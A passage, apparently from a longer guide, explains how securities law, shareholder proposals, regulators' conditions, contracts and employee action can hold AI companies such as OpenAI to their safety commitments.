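American securities law forbids misleading people who buy or sell a company's securities. Under Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a company may not make an untrue statement of a material fact, or leave out a fact needed to keep its statements from being misleading. The SEC can enforce the rule, and investors who lost money can sue.

The rule treats silence and half-truths differently. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over a pure omission under the rule's ban on misleading statements. It compared an omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. A company tells a half-truth if it tells investors that an institute tested its model, but not that the institute had an earlier version.

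Vague wording helps companies here too. Courts often dismiss claims based on general statements, such as a commitment to integrity, because they consider such statements *puffery*, which no reasonable investor would rely on. Investors also have to show that the statement affected the share price and that they lost money, so a lawsuit over a broken safety promise is unlikely to succeed if the share price didn't move.

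The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. Buyers can sue over a material misstatement in the registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI had filed for a share sale by June 2026, when several states subpoenaed it over the safety of ChatGPT's users. An asker should compare a company's framework with what it tells investors about its safety practices, because its lawyers will have checked the investor documents more carefully.

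The SEC has acted against false claims about AI, though in simpler cases. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI.

### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders of a listed company can ask for a vote on a proposal, such as one requiring a report on outside testing. The company may leave out a proposal it has already "substantially implemented". SEC staff have traditionally asked whether the company's existing policies and practices compare favourably with the proposal's requests and meet its essential objective. A company can pass this test without doing exactly what the shareholder asked.

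If a shareholder proposal asks for "a report on external testing", the company may be able to exclude it by pointing to a page on its website, but that page probably won't be enough if the proposal asks for each tester's name, the dates and the model version. The company can also exclude proposals that try to micromanage it, so a shareholder who copies detailed answer criteria into a proposal may avoid the first exclusion but fall under the second. A sensible compromise is to request a few facts and let the company choose the format.

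The AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, submitted a shareholder proposal asking Apple to report on its use of AI and disclose any ethical guidelines. Apple tried to exclude the proposal as a matter of ordinary business, a different ground from substantial implementation, but SEC staff disagreed. The proposal failed in February 2024 with about 37% of the votes. It wouldn't have bound Apple even if it had passed, but a board can't easily ignore a vote of that size.

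In November 2025 the SEC's staff announced that they would stop ruling on most companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals for the season ending in September 2026. Companies still had to notify the SEC, but they could largely decide for themselves whether they had implemented a proposal. Shareholders who disagreed had to sue or campaign.

### Conditions attached in advance

People who have something a company needs can set conditions before providing it. When OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit business in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could object. Cozen O'Connor's *CA And DE AGs Secure Safety And Oversight Commitments* (2025) reports that both secured safety commitments before letting it go ahead.

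One condition in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) was that, within a year, at least two directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, including the chair of its safety committee, could not also sit on the board of the for-profit company. Anyone with the two lists of directors can check whether OpenAI complied. Another condition, advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", is vaguer. Neither concerns how OpenAI tests its models, and the Hugging Face breach happened while the conditions were in force. But the conditions gave Delaware a continuing relationship with the company, and Delaware issued its subpoena about a year later.

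A contract can also name who judges whether the criteria have been met. A great deal of money was at stake in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and some of Microsoft's rights depended on when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, a notoriously vague term. In October 2025 the two companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have achieved it.

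A large customer could do the same for safety. A hospital group buying the invented company's model might withhold its first payment until it received the outside tester's signed statement, with the dates and the version. Unlike a member of the public, the customer could sue if the company broke the agreement. But small customers have to accept standard terms, and the public learns nothing from a confidential contract. A charity or investor could also make each instalment of funding depend on a registered question, as long as it was willing to stop paying.

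Reputational pressure requires no contract, but its effect is unpredictable. In autumn 2026 the leading American developers accepted a nonbinding White House framework that includes independent audits. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of global affairs as saying the companies would have to make the commitments "more specific". That is a good time for outsiders to send draft criteria, because a company that has just said its commitments must be more specific will find it awkward to refuse.

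Employees often know whether a company kept its promise, but they can lose their jobs for speaking up. Duball also reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been OpenAI's contact for outside reviewers of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. SB 53 protects some disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators.

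Staff have more power when they act together. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The principles had no expiry date and didn't require Google to give notice before changing them, and in February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge.
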